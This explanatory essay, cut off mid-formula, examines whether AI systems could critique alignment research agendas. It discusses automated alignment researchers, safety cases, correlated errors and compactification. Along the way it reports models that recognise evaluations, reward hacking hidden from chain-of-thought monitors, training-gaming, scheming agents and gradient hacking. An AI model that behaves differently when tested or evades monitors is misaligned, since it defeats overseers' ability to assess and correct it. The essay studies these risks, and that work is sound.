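# Using AI systems to critique and revise the alignment research agenda

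## What a research agenda is and how it can be wrong

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people who build or use it want. An aligned system may still lack the ability to succeed, and its aim may be bad. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out, it could run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Developers align today's models largely by judging their outputs and training them on those judgements, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023, expected this to fail for systems much smarter than people. They proposed building a roughly human-level AI system to do alignment research.

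AI agents now do part of that work. They write the code for alignment experiments, run the experiments and search for better training methods, but people set the questions. Some researchers propose that AI systems also criticize the questions. An AI system in that role is an agenda critic. It would try to show that the field is asking the wrong questions, or that researchers have divided the problem badly.

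### Agendas and decomposition

A research agenda is the set of questions that a field or laboratory works on, together with the assumptions and priorities that connect those questions to its goal. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published one in 2025 that aims to reduce the risk of egregious harm from AI systems acting autonomously and outside human control. Many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, so the team starts with honesty, which it also finds easier to define precisely than other parts of alignment. To get honest systems, it looks first to debate, a training game in which the winning strategy is supposed to be to give honest and accurate answers. Each of these steps is a judgement, so someone who doubted that debate will ever work could accept every theorem the team proves about it and still think the effort misplaced.

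No group can take on all of alignment at once, so researchers divide it into subproblems, work on these separately and then combine the results. The team at UK AISI does this by sketching a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a promising proposal and identifying the gaps in the argument. Where possible, the team restates a gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists who have never worked on alignment can solve it. The team describes most of the resulting questions as "parallelizable and modular".

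Dividing the problem into subproblems speeds up research, but the divisions may be in the wrong places. The team warns that dependencies between areas are often hard to spot. It adds that researchers who cannot see which problem matters most drift towards those that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect the rest. A reader commenting on the agenda said one could just as well start by asking how to make learning from human feedback work. The reader also sorted the team's subproblems into two groups and suggested that a third group might be missing. In the discussion that followed, one participant said the exercise had made exploration hacking (a model's deliberate avoidance of behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce) look like a larger part of the problem than before.

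Agendas also reflect who wrote them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a list of the kinds of project the Institute would like to fund, covers some subfields in far more detail than others. The Institute tells applicants not to read this as a ranking, since much of the difference comes from where its staff and collaborators have worked. But a human or AI newcomer who learns the field from such a list will still pick up its emphases.

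### A plan for automating the research

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that does alignment research with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built several from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent reads a survey of earlier work, proposes a way to train an undesired behavior out of a small model, writes up the proposal, trains the model, sends it to a separate program for scoring, and tries again.

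People made the decisions that come before this loop. They picked ten alignment failures, among them deception, sycophancy and privacy violation, and several benchmarks for each. They also defined the score. For each benchmark it is the share of the possible improvement that the trained model achieves,

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

and the agent tries to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a method that leaves even one benchmark at its baseline scores zero overall. This is a sensible guard against lopsided fixes. It cannot guard against a gap in the definitions. The behaviour that Chen and colleagues study under "deception" is stating something the model privately knows to be false when pressured. A model can also mislead by leaving things out, and nothing in a score built on that definition would reward an agent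 for curing the habit.

The larger plan into which such agents fit will serve as the running example from here on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, adapted it from proposals by Leike and others in order to show how it could fail. It has three steps:

1. Build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing evaluations, and confirm that they are not scheming, meaning that they do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
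2. Use these agents to build increasingly sophisticated safety cases for each successive generation of agents, automating more of the research along the way.
3. Hand over primary responsibility for the research once agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

Under the plan, Agent N works with human researchers to gather evidence about its successor, Agent N+1. They use this evidence to make an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Nobody can put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so the evidence has to come from alignment proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for alignment, such as a score on an honesty test.

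Early on, people set the targets and assemble the assessment, and agents optimise towards those targets. Later, agents propose metrics and whole lines of research, and people become more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. The choice of targets can therefore be wrong at either stage. Bowkis and colleagues worry in particular about metrics that agents devise, because every later study that optimises for a flawed metric inherits the flaw.

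### Errors of execution and errors of framing

Suppose an agent in this programme writes a test for scheming and saves it as scheming_test.py, where the model being tested can read the name. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make. It is an execution error, meaning a mistake in carrying out a given task, like a software bug or an invalid statistical test. The task itself was reasonable, and anyone who notices the name can change it and rerun the test.

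Suppose that every file has a harmless name, the code has no bugs and the statistics are sound. Agent N+1 passes a thousand honesty tests, and the researchers conclude that it will be honest when it works unsupervised. They are assuming that it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it can tell the difference, the results describe only its behavior in tests, and running more of them will not reveal the problem. This is a framing error, a mistake in what researchers ask, measure or assume that can remain even if they solve every subproblem well.

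There is some reason to take the example seriously. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of late 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the report and concludes that, without a change of course, we should expect later models in the series to always recognise them. A model that recognises a test need not behave worse outside it, and OpenAI found the new model's results similar to its predecessor's on most alignment evaluations. But the results would look similar whether or not the model behaves worse outside tests, so they can't settle the question.

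The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. Language models can detect authorship from subtle clues, so a model may recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. A team that fixes each such detail as it finds it is treating them all as slips, but they may all result from the false assumption that it is possible to write a test that a capable model will not recognise.

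Whole fields have made framing errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A more recent but less certain example comes from Alzheimer's research, where a 2006 paper helped cement the hypothesis that amyloid proteins cause the disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, and according to Transformer, the hypothesis may have misdirected the field for nearly twenty years. The hypothesis predated the paper and had other support, so the paper should not take all the blame. Still, later scientists could do careful work within a framing that was partly based on a bad result.

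Physics recovered from its mistakes because physicists could test their ideas and revise them when they failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on doing the same, since an overconfident safety assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

### Failures that belong to no subproblem

Decomposition allows errors that nobody working on a single part can see. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against bad intentions that appeared in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The training hid the intentions, but the model kept reward hacking, meaning it exploited loopholes in how its work was scored.

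This result could undermine the plan even if each group of agents succeeds at its task. One group reduces the bad intentions visible in chains of thought by training against them. Another builds a monitor that reads chains of thought and raises an alarm, and the monitor works on models that have not been trained this way. Both groups report accurate numbers. The developer then applies the training and the monitor to Agent N+1, which misbehaves without leaving the traces the monitor was built to catch. In the safety assessment, the developer counts both results in the agent's favour. This is a cross-cutting failure, one that can be seen only by considering several subproblems or results together. (Many pieces of evidence that rest on one shared assumption can fail together in a similar way.) More careful work inside either group would not have helped, because the mistake was treating training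 and monitoring as separate jobs.

### Why criticism of an agenda is mostly argument

Baker and colleagues ran an experiment to check the claim that such training hides a fault. Many criticisms of an agenda can't be checked this way. The relevant distinction is between empirical research, whose claims people can check by experiment, and conceptual research, which concerns what to aim for and how to measure it. People must judge conceptual research mainly by argument because they have no decisive test.

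Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt draw the line between empirical and conceptual research in slightly different places. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's work on relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sorts by subject. For him, empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments "for a given notion of what we're aiming for", and conceptual research means improving that notion. He therefore counts designing benchmarks as conceptual, although in current practice the same people often design the benchmark and run the experiments, and the benchmark is often the hardest part.

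Criticism of an agenda is largely conceptual by either standard, because it concerns the choice of aims and measures. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include critiques of alignment approaches that nobody can yet test, along with research agendas and overall strategies. Bowkis and colleagues likewise count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The classification can change with time. Carlsmith notes that some old theoretical disputes, such as those about deceptive AI systems, became open to experiment once models were capable enough. A good critic might speed this up by turning an objection into a test. If an objection can't be tested until after deployment, people have to judge it on its merits, and Carlsmith thinks humanity's record of judging such arguments,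 in philosophy or futurism, is fairly weak.

### What the agents inherit

These distinctions have become urgent because carrying out research is taking less human effort. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share of measured work at Anthropic in which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Both figures are the companies' own measurements and cover AI development generally, not just alignment.

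The choice of questions has moved much less. In the September edition of the same report, OpenAI stated that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas to pursue. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people direct research agents to build benchmarks, also found the human contribution pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for alignment, in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

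Under that arrangement, a framing error does more damage than it used to. A human group that measures the wrong thing wastes a few years and may notice the mistake along the way, but many agents working in parallel can produce a large body of results within weeks, all valid by the wrong measure. Cotton-Barratt concludes that if automated empirical work arrives first, specifying better metrics for it to target becomes a higher priority.

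Whether AI systems can help with that is much less certain. In 2026 notes on planning alignment research, David Africa judges that AI can help brainstorm ways to make a concern precise but cannot yet replace human judgement about whether the result captures the right concern. He thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. If he is right, an AI critic would produce plenty of objections that people would then have to sort. The case for agenda critics therefore depends on whether they would find real framing errors, given that they learned the field from the people who made those errors, and whether those people could recognise a correct critique among the many that merely sound convincing.

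## The roles proposed for AI systems

An AI system reviewing a research agenda could challenge its assumptions, search for failures that cut across its subproblems, argue for dividing the problem differently, or revise its priorities and metrics. Researchers have proposed something close to each of these roles, mostly in passing and within broader plans for automating alignment research. No laboratory or institute appears to have published a plan for a standing AI critic of its own agenda.

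### The early plans

In 2022 OpenAI described an approach to alignment in which it would train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The company already had models that criticized individual outputs. One pointed out flaws in a summary so that human readers would catch more of them, but it was not meant to assess the choice of task.

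Earlier that year Leike, then at OpenAI, had described the goal as a minimum viable product for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. Carlsmith uses the term for AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Criticising a strategy is one of those tasks, so a system that met this standard could serve as an agenda critic, although Carlsmith does not treat the critic as a separate role. He does not think that reaching the standard means handing the research over, since people could keep evaluating the work as it appeared and step in when they saw a problem.

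In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that developers can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. If people could in principle solve the problem, such a model could too. This assumes that people would eventually notice if they had framed the problem badly, but a model only as good as its makers might make the same mistake.

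### Carlsmith's sequence

Carlsmith expects empirical research to be easier to automate than conceptual research, because people can check it by experiment. He argues that automated empirical research can then help to automate conceptual research. Developers with agents that do empirical work as well as top experts could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods people use to evaluate research, then apply the best methods to conceptual work.

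People can evaluate research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Someone checking a string theory textbook for accuracy can read it, or can look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Carlsmith suggests experiments on both approaches. To test how much AI help improves people's evaluation of the work itself, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and see whether those readers catch them with AI help. For predictions about the future, they could run a simulated civilisation forward and compare the outcome with the forecasts.

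Researchers could train a model on problems at one level of difficulty and test it on the next level up, where they can still check the answers. The results would be evidence of how far to trust the model on problems that nobody can check.

This may seem circular, since developers would need sound ideas about alignment to build the system that supplies them. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can automate it. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first expert-level alignment researcher will not require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. The comparison with physics is weaker for an agenda critic, though, because experiments can show that an AI physicist is wrong, while people who train a critic need some prior idea of which criticisms are good.

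The sequence also means that agents would produce empirical work in bulk before anyone had an AI system they trusted to question the agenda's aims, so most criticism of the agenda in that period would have to come from people. Carlsmith thinks conceptual work could still help early on with setting strategy, choosing between empirical projects and strengthening safety cases.

### Attacking assumptions

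Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, comes closest to naming this role. After describing how hard strategic judgement is to automate, he writes, "We may need conceptual red-teaming", meaning a deliberate attack on the ideas behind a plan. He doesn't say whether people or AI systems would do it. Carlsmith includes the critique of untested alignment approaches in the research he wants to automate, but he doesn't say that a developer should use AI to critique its own agenda. Both writers therefore only imply the full role.

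In the plan for Agent N and Agent N+1, the critic would read the draft safety case for Agent N+1 along with the papers and discussions behind it. It would list the claims that the case depends on but nobody has defended, such as the claim that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. For each claim, the critic would give a reason for doubt and, if possible, an experiment that bears on it. The programme's leader would run the experiment, change the safety case or write down why the objection fails. Because a false objection can also be persuasive, the critic succeeds only if its objection is correct and changes what the researchers test or conclude.

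Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that looks similar. A red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help. The aim is to catalogue the errors that escape each kind of review. Because the errors are inside the papers, the exercise shows how well the reviewers find them but little about whether the papers address the right questions. To test an agenda critic in the same way, someone would have to plant a false assumption in the research plan.

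### Searching for cross-cutting failures

Bowkis and colleagues describe the need for this job in more detail than anyone else. In their example, Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be unsound.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say the developer starts with a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise from 4 to 1 by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 4,096 to 1. That leaves a chance of scheming of about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in that case all ten results would have come out as they did whether or not the agent was scheming.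 The factor drops to

1 / (0.8 × 1/1,024 + 0.2) ≈ 5,

and the chance of scheming is about 4.8%, roughly 200 times higher. Every paper may have reported its own result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so a reviewer who compares papers in pairs can still miss the problem.

A critic in this role would have to read the whole body of research, including work that no single team has reason to read. It would list the assumptions that results share and identify which results would fail if each assumption were false. It would also look for results that undermine each other, such as a training method that hides the bad intentions a monitor relies on seeing. The people assessing overall safety would use the list to adjust their estimate. If a later experiment refuted a shared assumption, one sign of success would be that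 the results the critic had grouped under that assumption failed while the others mostly held up.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing part of this skill by having agents make predictions about sets of correlated events. They also mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers can use to map dependencies between pieces of evidence. They state that someone must find these dependencies, but they do not propose a separate AI critic to do it.

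### Compactification

Human reviewers can't read thousands of papers. An agent could pick out the few that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers would then have to trust its choice. They propose an alternative called compactification, in which an agent periodically writes a few new research outputs meant to capture the lessons of the whole collection. A separate agent sees only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the compactification scores, and developers could train agents to raise this score.

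With 500 papers on honesty, for instance, the writing agent might produce five new studies. The predicting agent would read the five and answer questions about the 500, such as whether a certain kind of training had reduced deception when users applied pressure. Human reviewers would have five studies to check, so they could keep up with the research more easily. The safety assessment would also rest on fewer results, with fewer hidden dependencies between them.

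A predicting agent that already knows the field may guess many of the conclusions without reading anything, so the score should count only what the compactification adds beyond that baseline. A larger limitation is that the score rewards agreement with the original papers. If all 500 papers rely on the assumption that tests reveal how a model behaves after deployment, an excellent compactification will preserve that assumption without losing points.

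Compactification could still help a human or AI critic. An assumption that 500 papers share may be easier to see once they are reduced to five. The failed predictions may also be useful, since a conclusion that nobody could infer from the rest of the research is either an error or a sign that the usual account of the subject is missing something. Bowkis and colleagues present the idea as a direction for future research and report no trial of it.

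### Arguing for a different decomposition

Proposals for this job are the thinnest. The closest is the later stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, in which agents invent whole research paradigms. Their example of a paradigm is weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than they are. Its metric is the performance gap recovered,

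PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where each term is a score on the same task and the strong ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. An agent that invented such a paradigm would be dividing the problem in a new way. But in the sketch it does so by adding lines of research. No one gives it the job of arguing that the existing division is wrong.

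Carlsmith expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to require new research agendas and "reconceptualizations" that experiments can't immediately test, which again implies the role without stating it. He also writes about AI systems that help with decomposition, but he means dividing up the evaluation of a single piece of work.

A critic of the decomposition would need to read the agenda, the reasons for its divisions, and any results that no team considers its own. In the running example, it could propose replacing the two chain-of-thought projects (the training and the monitor) with the single question of which kinds of training leave a model's written reasoning informative. It would produce a new list of subproblems and an argument that solving them would get closer to the goal.

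When an AI system proposes a new way to divide alignment research into subproblems, it is difficult to say what would count as success. A failure that used to fall between two subproblems might now lie inside one, or specialists might make progress on a question that had been stuck. Neither would prove that the new division is better overall, since it will have gaps of its own that nobody has found yet. Whoever controls staff and computing power has to abandon work in progress to act on the proposal, so acting on a wrong critique wastes both.

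A smaller version of the job already looks practical. Africa gives the example of a model's "persona", which researchers might define as a state that its behaviour tends to return to, as a hidden variable, or as a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different experiments. An AI system can suggest twenty such definitions and leave a person to choose. Africa guesses that this kind of exchange could roughly double researchers' productivity when they are making questions precise.

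### Revising priorities and metrics

Bowkis and colleagues describe steering research as judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. In the later stage they describe, agents propose metrics to people who act like a funding body. The agents also increasingly assemble the overall safety assessments, which may drift towards concepts unfamiliar to people. This is the most explicit account of AI systems changing an agenda, and they offer it mainly as a warning. Although a funding body can turn down any proposal it receives, it can't easily tell when a better one is missing.

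In this role, the system would recommend a new metric or a new order of priorities after reading the definitions of the current metrics, the results scored with them, and a record of where time and computing power have gone. Researchers could test a new metric on models in which they had deliberately planted a failure, to see whether it detects failures the old one missed. They have no similar test for priorities, and by the time they learn that a neglected direction mattered, they have already spent the money on other work.

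Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics as conceptual research. He adds direct alignment work as a third category alongside empirical and conceptual research. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. He compares direct work to engineering and empirical research to science.

He moves metrics out of empirical research because it's easy to imagine automating everything else in empirical research but not metrics. An agent can find the training method that raises a score without being able to judge whether the score is worth raising. Improving the score's definition is theoretical work, which is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress.

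Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate alignment experiments without special encouragement, because running them takes much the same skills as running experiments to make AI more capable. For conceptual research, he thinks speeding up automation is probably good, despite the risk that it also helps develop dangerous technologies. His suggestions for doing so include better training data and benchmarks for conceptual research.

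Cotton-Barratt also thinks that automating conceptual research well would mean the alignment problem was "approximately done". A system that could do this research well could prepare the automation of the other two kinds of work and judge how much confidence their results deserve. Direct alignment work could also produce a safe system, but people would struggle to be confident that it had, and they would face the same question with each new generation of AI. He thinks the main purpose of automating the other two kinds of work is to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime.

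People can't know whether automated conceptual research has done a "good job" without a way to evaluate it, and the lack of one is what makes this research hard to automate. Even so, the argument gives a reason to want critics of metrics early. Cotton-Barratt observes that developers might understand how to train an aligned system better than they can measure whether it is aligned. In that case, optimising for their best metrics could produce a worse system than following their best guess about training, and a critic might be right to advise them to stop optimising for those metrics.

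He doesn't discuss AI systems that criticise an agenda, but improving "our understanding of what we're aiming for" covers much of what such a critic would do.

### Models that have reviewed their developers' assessments

The nearest thing to a working example is in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models to report how it tested them. For the Claude Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic gave another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, a near-final draft of the alignment section and relevant discussions from the company's internal Slack, and Mythos Preview wrote a review. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 also has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment".

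In its review for Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview recommended that Anthropic add an evaluation for training-gaming, in which a model works out what its graders reward and acts to satisfy them. Anthropic had no test aimed specifically at this behaviour, although it had seen hints of it. In about 0.1% of the training episodes Anthropic reviewed, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the stated intent of the task. The recommendation is a small case of an AI system proposing to revise the metrics. But the assessment document was almost finished when Mythos Preview commented on it, so the advice was more useful for the next assessment.

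AI systems did much of the other work in the Opus 4.8 assessment, within limits that people had set. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Two investigator models probed Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated sessions, using roughly 1,300 scenario descriptions that were mostly written by people, and a judge model scored its conduct on several dozen dimensions. The two investigators generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models. However, both were Claude models working from the same scenarios, so their agreement doesn't show that the scenarios covered the right things.

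In an exercise closer to a comment on aims, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read its constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and give its views. The model was responding to the goal of its own training, though Anthropic reported this in the card's chapter on model welfare, separately from the alignment assessment. Both exercises took place around the release of a particular model. A standing critic would also read the research plan between releases, while people could still change it easily.

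### Whether direction and taste will stay scarce

Some researchers doubt that AI systems will be ready for these roles soon. Africa names five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a task: how easily people can verify the result, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback comes, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task draws on. Setting a research agenda rates poorly on all five. In March 2026 he expected near-complete automation of well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and suspected that strategic judgement would be the last thing AI automates. He concludes that senior researchers with good taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, will become more valuable as execution takes less effort.

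His evidence is indirect. He calls the quantitative evidence on making questions precise "thin". On strategic judgement, he relies mostly on the fact that people who forecast that experiments will be automated have not forecast the same for direction-setting. Few people have tried to measure this skill, so the lack of forecasts may mean little. He also allows that taste could be a product of reasoning and search, in which case AI systems could acquire it suddenly.

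In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike accepts that taste could become a bottleneck but doubts that it would matter much. Decisions based on taste take up a small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. He also thinks developers can compensate for a model's poor taste. They could train it on examples of good judgement, or let it try many ideas, discard the uninteresting results and have it replicate the best.

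These remedies work best inside an agenda. Filtering results requires an idea of which are interesting, and that idea comes from the agenda. The time researchers spend on a decision is also a poor guide to its importance, since a team can choose its metric in an afternoon and then work towards it for a year. A reader's comment on the essay also objects that judgement is part of every step of research, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check it separately.

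Africa identifies a deeper disagreement about whether alignment needs strategic judgement at all. As he describes them, some optimists think it does not, because developers could make a safety case from many independent lines of evidence and would only have to weigh them. These optimists do not claim that AI systems will learn strategic judgement. But if the evidence is less independent than it looks, as in the example of the ten papers, someone still has to decide what it means as a whole.

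A critic needs less taste than a research director, because a critic that is usually wrong could still be useful if people could pick out its few good objections without too much effort, while a director who is usually wrong does harm. Africa recommends, with low confidence, that researchers test taste directly by having frontier models generate research directions and rating the results.

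## Theory: can an AI critic see errors it shares with the agenda?

An agenda critic is useful only if some of its correct objections are ones the field has missed. One reason to doubt that it will find any is that it learned what alignment research is from the people who wrote the agenda.

### How a critic could inherit a framing

A language model first learns to predict text, so most of what it knows about alignment comes from papers and forum posts by alignment researchers. It can reproduce both sides of an assumption they disagree about, but if they all take an assumption for granted, the training text contains few objections to learn from. Training on people's judgements also favours criticisms that the field already recognises, because raters will probably give a low score to an objection they find odd or beside the point.

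A competent critic would quickly object that Agent N+1 may behave differently in tests, because researchers have written a lot about models that recognise when they are being tested. A critic trained on the physics of 1880 would have found it harder to question the luminiferous aether, because nearly every text on light assumed it existed.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors, meaning errors that tend to occur together, to agents, human reviewers and the research process. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and agents trained against the same reward model (a program that scores outputs during training) pick up its biases. Human reviewers share systematic biases, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. Studies within a field share assumptions, methods and concepts, whoever carries them out.

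The sources of shared error that affect research papers also affect AI critics. Copies of one model share weights, the people who sort the objections share the field's biases, and every critic reads documents that use the field's concepts. Using a different model as the critic addresses only the shared weights.

Dependencies can also appear suddenly. Many papers might treat gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately steers its own training, as out of scope. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if Agent N+1 learns to do it, all those papers fail at the same time. A critic that accepted the same scope would have missed the problem too.

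### Reasons to expect more from an AI critic

A model has read far more widely than any alignment researcher, and an error that one field overlooks may be familiar in another. Psychologists, for instance, have long worried that people act differently when they know someone is watching. Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers notice things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. About 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. However, the scientists were less likely to rate the unmatched points as highly significant. This may mean that AI reviewers mostly add minor points, or that experts undervalue objections their field does not usually make.

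A developer can also run the same AI critic on a safety case a thousand times, far more than a human reviewer would tolerate. If the critic misses an error by chance, another run may catch it. Repetition helps much less if the model lacks the idea needed to recognize the error.

An AI critic has no career or grant to protect, so it could raise objections that people hold privately but seldom publish. For example, a researcher who doubts that debate will ever work may keep quiet while the people who fund debate are reading her grant application. This advantage doesn't help an AI critic find objections that nobody has thought of. Training on human approval may also recreate some of the pressure by teaching models to produce work whose faults reviewers don't notice.

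Bowkis and colleagues list "alien mistakes", errors unlike those people make, among the dangers of automated research, because reviewers may not know to look for them. This difference could be an advantage in a critic, since a model that makes unusual errors may also avoid some of the errors people make. One such critic could add a lot to a human team, but ten would add little more if they all differed from people in the same way.

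### Ten papers that share an assumption

The ten papers from Bowkis and colleagues, all based on one theory of agents' behaviour, also show why more evidence of the same kind may not help. Suppose again that each paper doubles the odds against scheming, but that the developer initially puts the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming at 50%. If the papers are independent, together they cut that chance to about 0.1%.

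Now suppose that the theory has a 20% chance of being false, and that the papers then tell the developer nothing, which leaves the chance of scheming at 50%. The estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

which is about a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, and more papers based on the same theory cannot reduce that term. A thousand of them would still leave a 10% chance of scheming. If five of the ten papers relied on a different theory, equally likely to be false and unrelated to the first, the chance would fall to about 3%.

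For simplicity, the calculation treats the theory as either right or useless, but a real theory may hold for some agents and fail for others. It also assumes that the theory is no more likely to fail if the agent is scheming. That is optimistic, since an ordinary theory might be more likely to mispredict an agent with a hidden objective.

The calculation also keeps the chance that the theory is false at 20% after the results come in, although ten favourable results ought to change it. How they change it depends on what happens when the theory fails:

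- If a false theory guarantees favourable results, ten in a row make it more likely that the theory is false, and the chance of scheming is about 17% instead of 10%.
- If a false theory turns each result into a coin toss, and a non-scheming agent would always have passed under a true theory, ten favourable results are strong evidence that the theory is true. The chance of scheming is then close to 0.1% again.

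The dangerous assumptions are those that could be false while the results still look good. One example is the assumption that an agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, since a scheming agent that recognises tests would pass them.

Somebody has to judge that the figure is 20%. A developer who never noticed the shared theory would in effect treat it as certain and report 0.1%. A critic who pointed out the theory, and gave a good reason to think it has a 20% chance of being false, would raise the estimate to 10% without finding a mistake in any of the papers.

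### Ten critics that share a blind spot

The developer might hope to find such assumptions by running many critics. Suppose it runs ten, each with a 20% chance of noticing that the theory is false. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Suppose instead that in 75% of cases a shared blind spot stops all ten, and in the other 25% each succeeds 80% of the time. Each critic still succeeds 20% of the time overall (0.25 × 0.8), so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference. But the chance that at least one of them succeeds is now

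0.25 × (1 − 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 25%.

Adding a second critic raises the chance from 20% to 24%, and the other eight together add one more point.

The blind spot also makes it less reassuring when the critics find nothing. Suppose the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the agenda contained an error of this kind. If ten independent critics find nothing, that chance falls to about 10%. If the critics share the blind spot, it falls only to 43%, barely lower than the 44% it would reach after one critic found nothing. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would be far too confident in its agenda.

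Real blind spots are rarely so absolute, and some critics will be better than others. The example also assumes that critics raise no false objections and that somebody recognises the correct objection. In practice, ten critics with different views would produce more bad objections for people to sort through.

### How alike the errors of different models are

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, against 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting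 than others, which would produce part of this agreement. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and, on the larger leaderboard, shared architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

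Chance agreement is how often two independent models would be expected to agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared, so the measure does not rise just because both models are usually right. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If an AI critic of the agenda has the same tendency, it may judge a research plan too leniently when a similar model helped to write it.

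A correlation can also be converted into a number of independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey statistics,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

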